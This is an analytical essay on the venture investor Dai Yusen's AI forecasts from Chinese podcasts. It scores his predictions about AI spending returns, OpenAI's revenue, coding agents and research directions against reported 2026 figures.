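# Dai Yusen's AI reviews and predictions on Zhang Xiaojun's podcast

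## Dai Yusen, Zhang Xiaojun's podcast and their reviews of the year

Dai Yusen (戴雨森) is a managing partner of ZhenFund, a Beijing venture capital firm that invests in companies at their earliest stage. In long conversations on a Chinese interview podcast hosted by the financial journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), he reviews the past months in artificial intelligence and predicts which companies will gain ground, whether the spending will pay off, and where research will go.

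Dai ran a company before he became an investor. According to ZhenFund, he dropped out of Stanford at 22 and returned to China to found a startup with a partner. Every venture capitalist they approached turned them down except Bob Xu, who gave them $200,000. Their first project failed within six months. They used their last 300,000 yuan to launch Jumei, an online retailer that grew to 10 billion yuan in annual revenue and listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2014 at a value of $4 billion. Its value then fell by 90%. In 2017, Dai joined ZhenFund, which Xu had founded in 2011 with Victor Wang and Anna Fang.

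Zhang's show, 张小珺商业访谈录 (roughly "Zhang Xiaojun's business interviews"), covers AI, the big technology companies and venture capital in interviews of two to seven hours. Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, an index page for the show, dates the first episode to 29 April 2022 and number 155, with Qian Cheng of the robot maker Ecovacs, to 21 October 2026. At this length, guests have time to explain their forecasts, so listeners can later check whether a forecast came true for the reason given or by luck.

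### The recordings

The number, date, title and length of any episode that Dai recorded with Zhang remain unconfirmed. Pod Engine lists five recent guests, none of them Dai, but the show has 161 entries, so this is weak evidence about whether he appeared. StationLM's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, another index page, shows that Zhang's turn-of-the-year review of large AI models for 2025 was episode 127, dated 24 December 2025, and that her guest was Guangmi (广密), not Dai.

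Dai's views from this period come from three recordings:

- 14 December 2025: 此话当真's *与 Koji 的 2026 开年对谈* (2025), a conversation with Koji Yang, who founded the podcast Crossing and is also a venture partner at ZhenFund.
- 31 December 2025: 科技早知道's *年终总结2* (2025), a 90-minute year-end episode of a technology podcast whose English name is What's Next. The host goes by Xu Laoshi, "Teacher Xu".
- Undated, but no earlier than May 2026: the conversation that Yopedia's *Dai Yusen's AI Investment and Ecosystem Analysis* summarizes without naming the show or the host.

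The third recording may be an episode of Zhang's podcast. In it, Dai imagines his own AI agent hiring "Zhang Xiaojun's agent" for what it knows about preparing interviews, an example that would come naturally if he were talking to Zhang. This is only a hint, since he could have used a well-known interviewer as an example on any show. Until we find a title or a host's name, we can't treat anything in these recordings as something Dai told Zhang.

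### Dai's review of 2025

On 科技早知道, Xu began by asking Dai what had surprised him in 2025. Dai said it was how quickly Chinese model companies had caught up. At the end of 2024, ZhenFund had already invested in the company behind the Kimi models, but Dai still thought Chinese developers were well behind in chips, data and money. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that a model gives better answers when it spends longer reasoning, and he wondered whether this new way of using computing power to improve models would give American companies a lead that Chinese ones couldn't close.

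Then DeepSeek released its R1 model at the start of 2025, Kimi K2 followed mid-year, and by December two more Chinese companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, were about to go public. The Chinese models came close to the American ones in performance, and the companies kept down both their training costs and the prices they charged developers. In January, Meta's Llama had been the standard among open models, which anyone can download and run, but Dai said Chinese models had taken over that market by December.

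Dai gave several reasons. The leading American laboratories kept improving, but in smaller steps than the jump GPT-3.5 had made, which made them easier to follow. Methods also spread, since researchers at DeepSeek or Kimi may be former classmates of those in the American laboratories, and followers can skip experiments that failed for the leader. Dai acknowledged that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also helped a good deal, but he insisted that the Chinese companies had ideas of their own. His examples were Kimi's work on the Muon optimizer, an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text.

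Dai said he had noticed DeepSeek's technique in the middle of 2024 and concluded then that Chinese companies could do more than imitate, yet he was still pessimistic six months later. So originality alone can't have changed his mind in 2025. The smaller steps at the frontier and the quick spread of methods probably explain more of the change. He also didn't estimate how much of the catching up came from distillation and how much from invention, and two good examples aren't enough to work that out.

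Agents surprised him less, because ZhenFund had expected them to take off. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, without a person directing each one. 此话当真 presents 2025 as the year agents arrived and Manus, a general-purpose agent from a ZhenFund company, as a sign that AI applications had become real products. On 科技早知道, Xu pointed out that Manus had very quickly reached $100 million in annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve).

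Much of what made such products usable was the software around the model, which gives it tools, context, memory and a working loop. In the 2026 conversation, Dai called this software the harness. He compared the model to a processor and the harness to an operating system, with users able to swap models as computer makers swap Intel chips for AMD. Critics had at first dismissed products like Manus as mere shells around other companies' models. According to Yopedia, by the time of this conversation the industry considered harnesses critical, partly because the user data they collect helps improve the next model.

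Xu asked whether Manus was a one-off. Dai thought an outlier usually means there are many similar teams behind it. People had said that China would have only one DeepSeek, and several strong teams then appeared. He expected the same of Chinese founders who build applications for the world market. A knowledge worker in Brazil uses an AI research or video tool much as one in Japan does, so a small team can sell the same product everywhere from the first day. Selling to large American companies is harder for a Chinese founder, who faces geopolitical suspicion and an unfamiliar market. The successes he listed therefore all sell general-purpose tools to individual professionals, and ZhenFund had backed all of them.

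Despite his enthusiasm, Dai did not predict mass adoption. When Xu asked whether personal agents would be doing much of people's daily business in 2026, Dai sided with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had spoken of a decade of agents. Dai complained that every AI company now calls its product an agent. He reserved the word for a system that takes a goal from a person, plans how to reach it, acts, checks its own work and corrects course. He likened this to level 3 in self-driving, and an assistant that still needs watching to level 2.

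Self-driving was also Dai's main argument for patience. Ten years earlier, a car could already drive itself for a dozen miles. The time and money since then had gone into handling rare situations, recovering from mistakes, and settling who is responsible for an accident. Agents have a milder form of the same problem. Generative models work by probability, so some errors are unavoidable, and they occur where no human would make them, such as in deciding whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Suppose an agent produces ten times as many reports, but perhaps 5% are wrong. Its user must either check everything, which takes up the time saved, or send the reports out unchecked. Dai thought agents need to be nearly as accurate as self-driving cars.

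Xu objected that people are harsher on AI than on each other. Human assistants also book the wrong flight, he said, and nobody dies as a result. This is a fair objection to the comparison, since many office errors do little harm and are easy to undo. But Xu, who was building an AI browser himself, also raised a problem that supports Dai's caution. An employer learns over some weeks what a human assistant can and can't do. A model's limits change with each version, so users have to keep relearning them, which most people won't do, apart from a small group of keen users.

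Dai then divided the market into professional tools and entertainment, which answers part of Xu's objection. Professionals pay for tools that save them hours, and they can judge the output. When Dai researches an industry, which once took an analyst, he now starts with a rough version from an AI, which he reads and checks. In entertainment, errors hardly matter. Chinese studios use AI to turn web novels into animated comic series for people who no longer read long texts, and AI clips of cats diving into swimming pools also find an audience. He likened this to the theory in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that new technology usually wins first at the low end of a market. Video companies such as Runway had set out to disrupt Hollywood, the most demanding customer, and had made slow progress. On this account, adoption lagged where a mistake costs money and somebody has to take responsibility for the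 result, and moved quickly elsewhere.

By mid-2026 Dai had added an argument about organizations. Factories with steam engines arranged their machines around one central shaft. Electric motors made the shaft unnecessary, but the large gain came only when owners rebuilt the factory as one flat floor with a production line. He argued that established companies in 2026 are at a similar point because their data and working knowledge sit where an AI system cannot access them, and that reorganizing may take a decade. New companies avoid the problem by giving AI a part in management and software development from the start. The analogy explains why a capable model might change little in an old firm for years, but it doesn't help distinguish a firm that is slowly reorganizing from one for which the tools aren't worth the money.

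Dai's label for 2026, the "Year of R", came out of this review, and he and Yang presented it on 此话当真 in mid-December 2025. The three Rs are Return, Research and Remember. Return is the profit, added revenue or cost savings that buyers of AI get from their spending. Research stands for new methods, on the view that existing training methods still yield gains but no longer leaps. Remember refers to products that retain what they learn about their users. The accompanying advice to founders was to bet on what the technology would be able to support in six to twelve months.

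### What ZhenFund owns

Dai's firm, ZhenFund, invests in the industry he makes predictions about. His investments, according to ZhenFund, include Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi; Genspark, which makes an agent for research and office work; YouWare; and vLLM, whose software runs language models efficiently. His colleague Yuan Liu was the first to invest in Manus, and another partner, Emma Yin, backed the video companies HeyGen and Opus Clip. According to Yopedia, the firm aims to be the largest investor in a company's first round, so these stakes are unlikely to be very small. Dai also mentioned adjusting his portfolio in 2026 towards makers of storage, processors and other hardware in short supply, which gives him a financial interest in data center spending.

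He is open about all this. On 科技早知道 he named the main holdings within his first minutes, and Xu remarked on the bias when asking about Manus. Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, though. His view that Chinese models are close behind American ones helps Moonshot AI, as does any forecast that OpenAI will lose ground. In 2026 he advised founders to build general-purpose products and gave Manus and Genspark as examples. An early-stage investor also needs later investors to pay higher prices for the same companies, which they do more readily when the general outlook is hopeful.

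By the same reasoning, Dai's statements against his own interest deserve more weight. He has stakes in several agent companies, so he gains nothing by telling listeners that dependable agents may be ten years off, or that AI companies could disappoint in 2026. Those statements could still be wrong, but a wish to promote his investments doesn't explain them.

### How to judge the predictions

To test a prediction, we need to know exactly what the speaker said, by when it should happen, and what observable result would decide it. Dai's exact wording is hard to establish because the machine transcript of his talk on 科技早知道 renders Karpathy as "Andrew Capacity", and Yopedia's summary also garbles company names. A precise figure from either needs a second source before we rely on it. Where Dai named a year, the deadline is the last day of that year, so in early December his forecasts for 2026 still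 have a few weeks to run.

A prediction has held if what Dai predicted happened as he worded it and by the deadline. It has partly held if only some of its separable parts came true, or if the direction was right but the size or date was clearly wrong. It has failed if the deadline passed without the result, or if events have already ruled the result out. It is "too vague" if no outcome could have counted against it, and "too early" if the deadline lies ahead and the matter is still open. Dai says he holds strong opinions weakly and changes them when the reasons behind them change. That is sensible in an investor, but a revision counts as a new prediction from the day he makes it, and the old one is still judged as he worded it.

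The date of the recording matters here because Dai recalled his late-2024 expectations a year later, when he knew the outcome. He admitted that his doubt about Chinese companies was wrong, and that recollection is more credible because people seldom invent their mistakes. He also expected agents to take off in 2025, which they did in the sense that products such as Manus found paying customers. ZhenFund's early investment in Manus is some evidence that the firm believed this at the time. But his recollection provides no fixed wording and no threshold for "taking off", so the forecast is too vague to score.

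The same test is hard to apply to the best-known line of his outlook for 2026. Dai called 2026 the first big year for AI companies to hand in their homework, and said he saw a risk that they would not do it well. The statement has a clear deadline and subject, but a "risk" is compatible with both success and failure, so the statement can be tested only against the particular results he said he would look for.

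## The prediction that 2026 would test whether AI spending pays

Dai said that AI companies would have to hand in their homework in 2026, meaning that they would have to show users and revenue. This was the Return in his "Year of R". He explained on 科技早知道 that investors had until then seen AI as a field still doing research and had not asked much of it. By the end of 2025, the sums invested had become very large, and much of the new money came from people who wanted to see customers and sales.

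Dai expected AI to pay off very well in the long run but had doubts about 2026. He cited Amara's law, the idea that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He thought expectations had already begun to shrink. In 2023 many people were talking about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, arriving by 2027. Two years later investors were tracking ChatGPT's daily users month to month and asking how it would sell advertising.

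### Why he sold shares while the chips were busy

Xu mentioned hearing on "Xiaojun's podcast" that Dai had sold all his shares, and asked whether Dai expected a bubble to burst. The machine transcript gets a character in the name wrong, but Xu almost certainly meant Zhang's show. Dai replied that he wasn't completely out of the market. He had held less when he made that recording, and had bought some shares back the week before he spoke to Xu. So he had probably recorded an episode with Zhang by the end of 2025. The remark about selling his shares is the only one on Return that we can trace to her show, and we have it only secondhand, from Xu.

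Dai warned that he is an amateur in the stock market and a trader by temperament. He models himself on Stanley Druckenmiller, a hedge fund manager known for making large bets and reversing them quickly, rather than on the patient Warren Buffett. He thinks money is easiest to make while few people believe in a trend. At the end of 2024, many investors feared that AI companies would cut their capital spending. Dai stayed optimistic because he could see demand coming from coding tools and from agents such as Manus, which used huge numbers of tokens (the units of text that a model reads or writes, and that sellers usually charge for). A year later, most investors had noticed the same demand, so he no longer had that advantage.

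He also rejected a popular argument that there was no bubble. The argument was that much of the newly laid fibre-optic cable sat unused after the internet crash of 2000, whereas every GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models, was busy in 2025. Dai answered that the crash had begun in March 2000, while companies were still building at full speed. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they fall before anyone sees idle equipment. He said an investor who waits for idle GPUs before selling may find that prices have already dropped by 50%. He gave that figure as an illustration and did not forecast how far AI shares would fall, or when.

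His advice on individual shares followed from this. He distrusted shares that everybody already liked, which at the time included Google, and was more interested in Amazon because investors had marked it down. He thought patient Microsoft shareholders could buy more after a large fall. He still held Tesla.

Dai did not think a bubble would be all bad. Drawing on a book he called *Boom*, he distinguished bubbles based on a belief in a different future from those based on a belief that nothing will change, such as the belief that Chinese house prices would always rise. In his account, losses from the first kind fall mainly on professionals who can afford them, and useful infrastructure and inventions survive, while the second kind ruins cautious people and leaves nothing behind. With this view, Dai can stay optimistic about AI whether AI shares rise or fall, so only his short-term claims can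 be tested.

### From tokens to profit

In December Dai wanted to know whether AI companies could sell their products. By mid-2026 he was asking the harder question of whether customers gained anything from buying them.

In Dai's account, a company buys tokens, the model turns them into output such as software, and that output has to produce a result such as more revenue, lower costs or higher profit. Anyone can check the first two steps by looking at the bill and the code. The huge investment in data centers assumes that the third will follow, but Dai thought nobody had shown this yet. He added that Amazon and other cloud companies were now raising outside capital to build, which gives them less time to show that the spending produces results.

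He gave the example of AI coding tools, which may give a company the capacity of ten times as many engineers. But its revenue doesn't rise tenfold, because revenue wasn't limited by how much code the company could write, and it still has to work out what customers want.

Suppose a software company employs ten engineers at $150,000 each. They build ten features a year, and two of them sell, bringing in $1 million each. The company then buys AI coding tools, which cost $12,000 in tokens for every feature built.

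| Illustrative case | Features built | Features that sell | New revenue | Engineers' pay | Tokens | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 2 | $2.0m | $1.5m | $0 | $0.5m |
| Tenfold output, sales keep pace | 100 | 20 | $20.0m | $1.5m | $1.2m | $17.3m |
| Tenfold output, one more feature sells | 100 | 3 | $3.0m | $1.5m | $1.2m | $0.3m |
| Same output, one engineer | 10 | 2 | $2.0m | $0.15m | $0.12m | $1.73m |

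Dai worries about the case where only one more feature sells. Output has risen tenfold and revenue by half, yet the company has less left over than before it bought any AI. But his example deals only with revenue, although his chain counts lower costs as a result. In the table, a company that builds the same ten features with one engineer earns nothing extra from customers and still more than triples what it has left over. The example therefore shows that output is a poor measure of return, but not how many buyers are saving money.

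### The cuts in token use

Dai had some evidence that the last link was failing. He said that many companies that had used large numbers of tokens in March 2026 had already cut back by the mid-2026 conversation. He took this as a sign that the tokens had not delivered enough value.

Other reporting from the same months supports part of this. In June 2026, The Information ran an interview with its reporter Laura Bratton about fast-growing AI budgets and businesses looking for cheaper alternatives to Anthropic and OpenAI. But a business that moves to a cheaper model can lower its bill while using as many tokens as before, and one that does use fewer tokens may have stopped wasting them. In the illustration, the company with one engineer buys a tenth of the tokens its busier versions do, and it does better than the version whose extra features mostly fail to sell. The cuts strongly suggest that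 buyers had begun to watch the cost, but they are only weak evidence that AI wasn't worth paying for.

### What sellers earned and what buyers gained

If the test Dai set in December 2025 was to show sales, the two largest American model companies passed it early, and the risk he saw did not come about. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Skilled forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

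This revenue is much weaker evidence of whether the buyers benefit. In the illustration, the seller of tokens collects $1.2 million whether the customer ends up with $17.3 million or $0.3 million. Real customers may also buy tokens to experiment, or because they fear falling behind a competitor. A startup may pay for them with its investors' money long before it has any profit. Several years of continued purchases would be better evidence, since most companies eventually stop buying what doesn't help them. Because the revenue has grown so fast, it comes largely from purchases too recent to provide that evidence.

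Token revenue can also understate how much buyers gain from AI. Dai had argued in December that people might use far more tokens without the sellers earning far more. Internet users transfer vastly more data than they did twenty years ago, he said, but they don't pay their internet provider a hundred times as much. Most of the extra money went to the shops, advertisers and services that people reached through the connection. If AI follows this pattern, token revenue could level off while buyers' gains keep growing.

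Productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work, is closer to what Dai was asking about. The economist Jason Furman reviewed the evidence in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) and called the signs of gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Neither figure measures a return to buyers, because the construction is part of the cost that AI's customers must eventually cover, and the rise in shares reflects what investors hoped to earn.

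National statistics can miss real gains confined to a few companies, and they would show little so far if Dai is right that established firms need a decade to reorganize. Still, Furman's reading matches what Dai said in mid-2026. As of November, there was no clear economy-wide evidence for the last link in the chain.

### Zhu Xiaohu's view

Zhu Xiaohu, an early investor in the ride-hailing company Didi, looks at the same spending from the seller's side. 饶 (2026) interviewed him in early September for a Tencent news column, in *对话朱啸虎*. Zhu had predicted at the start of the year that investors would stop valuing AI companies by their stories and begin to ask about returns, and he now thought this had happened. In 2025, a technology company's shares jumped when it announced more capital spending, but in 2026 they fell, and fell further if the company had to borrow or issue shares to pay for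 it.

He explained the change with some arithmetic. Coding and video were the uses of AI that had taken off fastest, but he put the world market for coding at $200 billion to $300 billion, too little to support capital spending of $1 trillion a year. He also expected competition to push gross margins on selling model access down to 10% or 20%, as in water and electricity, because a rival with an equally good model at a tenth of the price could take a company's customers overnight. At those margins, even $300 billion in sales would leave only $30 billion to $60 billion before other costs. Zhu therefore looked to the much larger market for office work to make up the difference.

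Zhu feared that price cuts would hurt sellers, but they would help the buyers Dai worried about. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the example company that sells only one more feature would keep $1.38 million instead of $0.3 million, and its AI tools would easily pay for themselves. AI could therefore be worth buying even if the companies selling it turn out to be poor investments.

Zhu was a satisfied customer of WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent. His firm used it to analyze the monthly accounts of its portfolio companies, a job that used to take people several days. He didn't say how much it cost or saved, and Tencent itself published the interview.

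The two investors disagreed most directly about what would reveal a bubble. Zhu saw none in the industry as a whole, although he thought some companies valued at over a trillion were bubbles. He argued that any finished data center found customers at once and that demand for AI hardware was growing far faster than supply. Dai had rejected this argument in December. Zhu expected the bubble to burst when revenue growth slowed or stopped, but by Dai's reasoning, an investor who waits for that signal will sell too late.

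### The share falls of autumn 2026

AI shares rose a long way before they fell, and investors who stayed out missed the gains. In June, 经济观察报's *看空AI的基金经理们绷不住了* (2026) described Chinese funds that had put nearly everything into AI computing and communications companies. Six funds run by one manager, Jin Zicai, had each gained more than 400% in a year. Yang Dong, a respected manager who refused to buy AI infrastructure shares at hundreds of times earnings, had to apologize to his clients for his losses. Dai was talking mainly about American shares, but the Chinese examples show how costly it can be to leave a bubble early. Dai himself had bought shares in makers of scarce hardware by mid-2026.

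In the American market, the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 5.5% on 5 November, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). After another drop on 4 December, it was slightly lower than after the November fall, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

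Dai was right about the order of events. Shares fell only about two months after Zhu had described hardware as scarce, so an investor waiting for idle chips would have had no warning. This supports Dai over Zhu, but only modestly, because a 12% fall is far from the collapse of 2000 and Zhu had already noticed that investors were punishing heavy spending. Dai gave neither a size nor a date for the fall, so his warning was too vague to score as a forecast of it.

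The fall doesn't show that AI spending doesn't pay, either. Reuters reported that investors were worried about returns on AI spending, but also about how companies would finance it and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. A company that earns a good return can also lose market value if its shareholders had hoped for a better one.

Some of the largest losses came from how concentrated investors' holdings were and when they bought. 阿尔法工场's *当AI信仰遭遇83%的回撤* (2026) describes a Chinese private fund that was up 257% for the year in June and had since lost most of its value through extremely concentrated holdings of AI shares. If the 83% fall in the title began from that June level, a client who had been in the fund since January would have lost about 39%, and one who joined in June would have lost 83%.

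## The prediction that OpenAI would lose ground

Dai also doubted that OpenAI would keep the lead it had held since launching ChatGPT. According to Yopedia, he predicted that its revenue would decline, and by mid-2026 he thought he had been partly right. Subscription growth had slowed and advertising had made less progress than expected, but companies had spent far more on coding tools than he had foreseen.

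### What Dai predicted

The show, date and exact wording of this prediction are unconfirmed. It may come from the episode with Zhang that Xu had heard by December 2025, but nothing links the two. The word "decline" is also doubtful, because Yopedia's machine summary garbles both names and figures. In the summary, a company called "Antelope", presumably Anthropic, reaches $1 billion a month by the end of 2026, but Anthropic was already earning about two and a half times that in April. Dai may have predicted a fall in revenue, slower growth or a missed target.

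His later assessment suggests that he meant the prediction in one of its milder senses. A company whose subscriptions grow more slowly still earns more than before, so slower growth wouldn't have made a prediction of falling revenue even partly right.

The reasons he gave on 科技早知道 also point to slower growth. Xu said ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users, 5% of whom paid. At $20 a month, the price Dai used as an example, those 50 million subscribers would bring in $12 billion a year. To double that revenue, OpenAI would need to add another billion users who subscribe at the same rate, raise the paying share to 10%, or charge $40 a month.

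Dai expected the number of users and the share who pay to keep rising, but thought ChatGPT had already won most of the billion people who were easiest to attract, those who follow technology, value their time and want to get more done. Google was competing on price with its Gemini models, so OpenAI had to defend its market share and couldn't push many free users into paying. He also found it hard to imagine an ordinary person who pays $20 a month today paying $200 or $2,000 in ten years.

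Dai didn't expect advertising to make up the difference quickly. American online sellers spend a fairly stable share of their sales on advertising, and ChatGPT would be advertising the same goods and services as Google and Meta, so most of its advertising income would have to come out of theirs. Google and Facebook had also needed years to find advertising formats that suited their products. Facebook tried small banners and game advertisements before succeeding with advertisements in the news feed. He thought the new money would come from AI doing work that people previously couldn't get done.

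Xu then asked about OpenAI's plans to spend about a trillion dollars on computing capacity. Dai said he didn't know how much of this the company would manage, perhaps only half. He was still wondering whether OpenAI would turn out more like Google or Yahoo, which was the best-known website of the 1990s before Google overtook it. He saw a risk that OpenAI, like Yahoo, had made the first representative product of a new technology without building a strong enough barrier against competitors.

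This was a worry more than a forecast, and Dai said he had no good answer. He distrusted Google's shares partly because chatbots threatened its search business, and he noted that the memories users had built up in ChatGPT tied them to it. Zhang also interviewed Yao Shunyu, a Google DeepMind researcher. According to Sozai's *Yao Shunyu*, a transcript of that episode, Yao thinks the abilities of models have become a commodity, which makes the user's experience more important. If so, OpenAI can't rely on having the best model, but a product that people already know and use is worth more.

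Doubts about OpenAI were common by then. Three weeks before Dai's episode came out, *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount* (Vlastelica, 2025) reported that investors had turned against companies tied to OpenAI. Dai shared this pessimism, but his reasons were more specific.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earned

OpenAI's revenue rose in early 2026. *The OpenAI trajectory* (2026), a blog post that tracks predictions about the company, reports that its annualized revenue grew from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $25 billion in February. Figures from the technology critic Ed Zitron, who expects OpenAI to collapse, also show growth. 财经会议圈's *大空头1.5万字长文引争论*, which summarizes his July essay, puts revenue at $13.07 billion for 2025 and $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, about 75% above the 2025 quarterly average.

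Growth may then have slowed sharply. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), in a note added in June 2026, still put annualized revenue at roughly $25 billion. Rounding could conceal a few billion dollars of growth, or the figure may have been a few months old. But the reports on users fit a slowdown. In May, *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Hasn't Revived ChatGPT’s Flatlining Growth* (Media, Ads + Commerce, 2026) reported that growth had stalled despite OpenAI's emergency effort to improve the product. In June, *Will OpenAI die soon?* (2026), by the market research seller New Market Pitch, gave figures of tens of millions of subscribers and apparently just over a billion monthly users of the app, roughly the same number of monthly users as Xu had given in December.

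Meanwhile Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, grew much faster. Its October figure comes from 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), which reports on a letter by hedge fund manager Leopold Aschenbrenner. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, so he has an interest in a high number.

| Date | OpenAI, annualized revenue | Anthropic, annualized revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
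| Early 2025 | – | $1bn | 凤凰网 |
| May 2025 | about $8bn | – | FutureSearch |
| End of 2025 | about $20bn | – | *The OpenAI trajectory* |
| April 2026 | about $25bn | about $30bn | *The OpenAI trajectory* |
| June 2026 | about $25bn | – | FutureSearch |
| October 2026 | – | $81bn | 凤凰网 |

Benjamin Todd's count of $100 billion for the two companies combined by July doesn't fit these figures well. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate from April to October, it would have reached about $49 billion in July, leaving OpenAI with about $51 billion, twice its June figure. If OpenAI was still at $25 billion, Anthropic must already have been at $75 billion and then grown very little until October. OpenAI's summer revenue is therefore uncertain, but it is unlikely to have fallen, because even if Anthropic had already reached its October level by July, OpenAI would have had $19 billion, about the same as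 at the end of 2025.

If Dai meant that revenue would fall, he was wrong at least through July. If he meant that growth would slow, the spring figures support him, though a jump to $51 billion in July would count against him. If he meant that OpenAI would miss a target, the prediction can't be checked without knowing the target. He most likely meant that revenue would disappoint, which partly held, since he was right about subscriptions and wrong about coding. The advertising part has weaker support because Yopedia gives no amount and doesn't explain whose expectations OpenAI missed.

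OpenAI did lose its lead, but not in the way Dai had feared. In December he named Gemini as the challenger and worried that another product would replace ChatGPT. Instead, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, in March by Dai's account or in April according to *The OpenAI trajectory*, while ChatGPT kept its enormous audience. Yahoo's decline took years, so it is too early to rule out the comparison.

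It also remains unclear whether he was right to doubt the spending plans. By mid-May OpenAI had raised $122 billion in a funding round that valued it at $852 billion. The money raised would last about seven years if OpenAI used up $17 billion a year, the amount Zitron's essay forecasts for 2026, but it's only a fraction of a trillion dollars.

### What Dai missed about coding

Dai underestimated how much companies would pay for coding agents. According to Yopedia, he attributed the surge in spending to advances in Claude 4.5 and 4.6. Agents could now complete long programming tasks that earlier agents could not, which made them worth paying for.

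A ChatGPT subscriber pays $20 a month however many questions he asks, so subscription revenue can grow only with the number of subscribers or the price. Business customers often pay by use, and long tasks use many tokens, so revenue from coding agents can also grow with the amount of work each customer gives them. If companies spent $1,000 a month on tokens for each engineer, one million engineers would bring in $12 billion a year, as much as the 50 million subscribers in the earlier example.

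Aschenbrenner takes this reasoning much further, predicting that OpenAI and Anthropic will together pass $1 trillion in annualized revenue by the end of 2027. One way he reaches that total is with 50,000 business customers paying about $20 million each. 凤凰网 reports that professional investors mostly expect Anthropic to reach between $120 billion and $200 billion by then. His calculation shows how a small number of customers could outspend a billion consumers, but it doesn't establish that so many companies would find $20 million of work worth buying.

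Dai already had most of what he needed to predict this. At the end of 2024, he was optimistic about chips because of demand from coding tools and agents, and he said new money would come from getting more work done. But when he discussed OpenAI in December, he talked mainly about ChatGPT's users, subscriptions and advertising. He seems to have judged it as a consumer internet company and given too little weight to what it could sell to businesses.

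OpenAI shared in the growth through Codex, its coding agent. By May 2026, in Dai's account, Codex was gaining more new users than Anthropic's Claude Code. It offered a similar service at about half the price, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model had narrowed the gap in quality. Dai also thought people who had spent a long time setting up Claude Code had little reason to switch. This would help Anthropic keep its existing customers while OpenAI competed for new ones, though each new customer would bring OpenAI less revenue at the lower price.

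### What he changed

Dai bought his shares in makers of scarce hardware after this mistake. One category he named, "storage", probably includes memory chips, since the usual Chinese word, 存储, covers both. He didn't explain the choice in detail, but agents need this equipment whichever company's model they use, so he could profit from the growth of coding without picking a winner. The purchases also avoided a problem he had seen with Nvidia in December. Google had shown that it could train and run its models on its own chips, which gave Nvidia's customers an alternative that could reduce Nvidia's profit margins.

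Without the dates, prices and amounts of the purchases, we can't tell whether they paid off. Aschenbrenner's fund, which made similar bets on Anthropic, memory chips and computing capacity, lost 65% of its value in the third quarter of 2026. Memory chips may not have caused the loss, but an investor can be right about the demand for AI and still lose money by buying at the wrong time.

Dai tries to drop a strong opinion when the reasons for it change. He compares the market's feedback to reinforcement learning, a training method that adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs receive. He says getting "hit in the face" by the market is a source of happiness for an early investor.

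The rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because most of his reasons for doubting OpenAI held up. ChatGPT's growth did slow, and by his account advertising did take time. The forecast went wrong because he had given too little weight to another source of revenue, and rechecking his original reasons wouldn't have revealed that. He had described the same error on 科技早知道, using the example of some skilled investors who bet against Nvidia because it had unsold inventory left over from gaming and cryptocurrency mining. They were right about the inventory but lost money because demand from AI mattered far more.

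### Dai's comparison of the two companies

Dai attributes Anthropic's rise partly to how its leaders run it. He says that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sends staff a memo on his thinking every two weeks and that every job candidate has an interview about values, so the company moves in one direction. At OpenAI, he says, well-known researchers pursue their own ideas, and Sam Altman, who used to run the startup investor Y Combinator, hands out resources like an angel investor. Dai thinks this is why OpenAI often neglects products after releasing them.

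Dai acknowledged that Anthropic is fairly closed to people in China and that most of what he knows about it is secondhand. His criticism of OpenAI makes sense, though it is a little surprising from an angel investor. A fund can let most of its companies fail if a few do very well, but a company that neglects a product lets down the customers who use it.

Dai's own account of Anthropic's success with coding makes central direction a weaker explanation for it. He says the company didn't originally set out to specialize in coding, and that its models got better at it as their training data included more code. Amodei's leadership may have helped Anthropic concentrate on this strength, but by Dai's account it didn't create the strength. Codex's growth in the spring also shows that OpenAI could catch up quickly in a product it cared about, despite its many separate projects.

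## The predictions about research, memory and agents

The other two Rs in Dai's "Year of R" were Research and Remember. Research meant progress that needs new ideas as well as more computing power, and Remember meant products that get to know their users. Building on both ideas, Dai expected agents to work for longer without supervision and eventually to hire one another.

### New methods of building AI

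Dai expected gains but no more leaps from existing methods, which train a model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. He told Xu on 科技早知道 that AI able to teach itself from a few examples would probably require a breakthrough. He cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had said that the years of scaling were giving way to years of research.

Dai named two candidates, continual learning and world models. Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning from use after its training ends. Without it, developers have to patch a model's knowledge by hand. In one example from the conversation, they put in a model's standing instructions that Trump was now president, because it would otherwise have answered Biden. A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action, such as what happens to a cup when a robot pushes it.

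Dai doubted that the big laboratories were the best place for this work. They compete on benchmarks, users and revenue, so a researcher who pursues a different method ends up outside the mainstream. He thought this was why well-known researchers were founding new laboratories, such as Sutskever's SSI, where they could follow their own ideas without having to release something within months. Xu saw more room for progress with existing methods. He thought developers still made poor use of the data they had, and he understood that much of the improvement in Google's Gemini 3 had come from better work on data.

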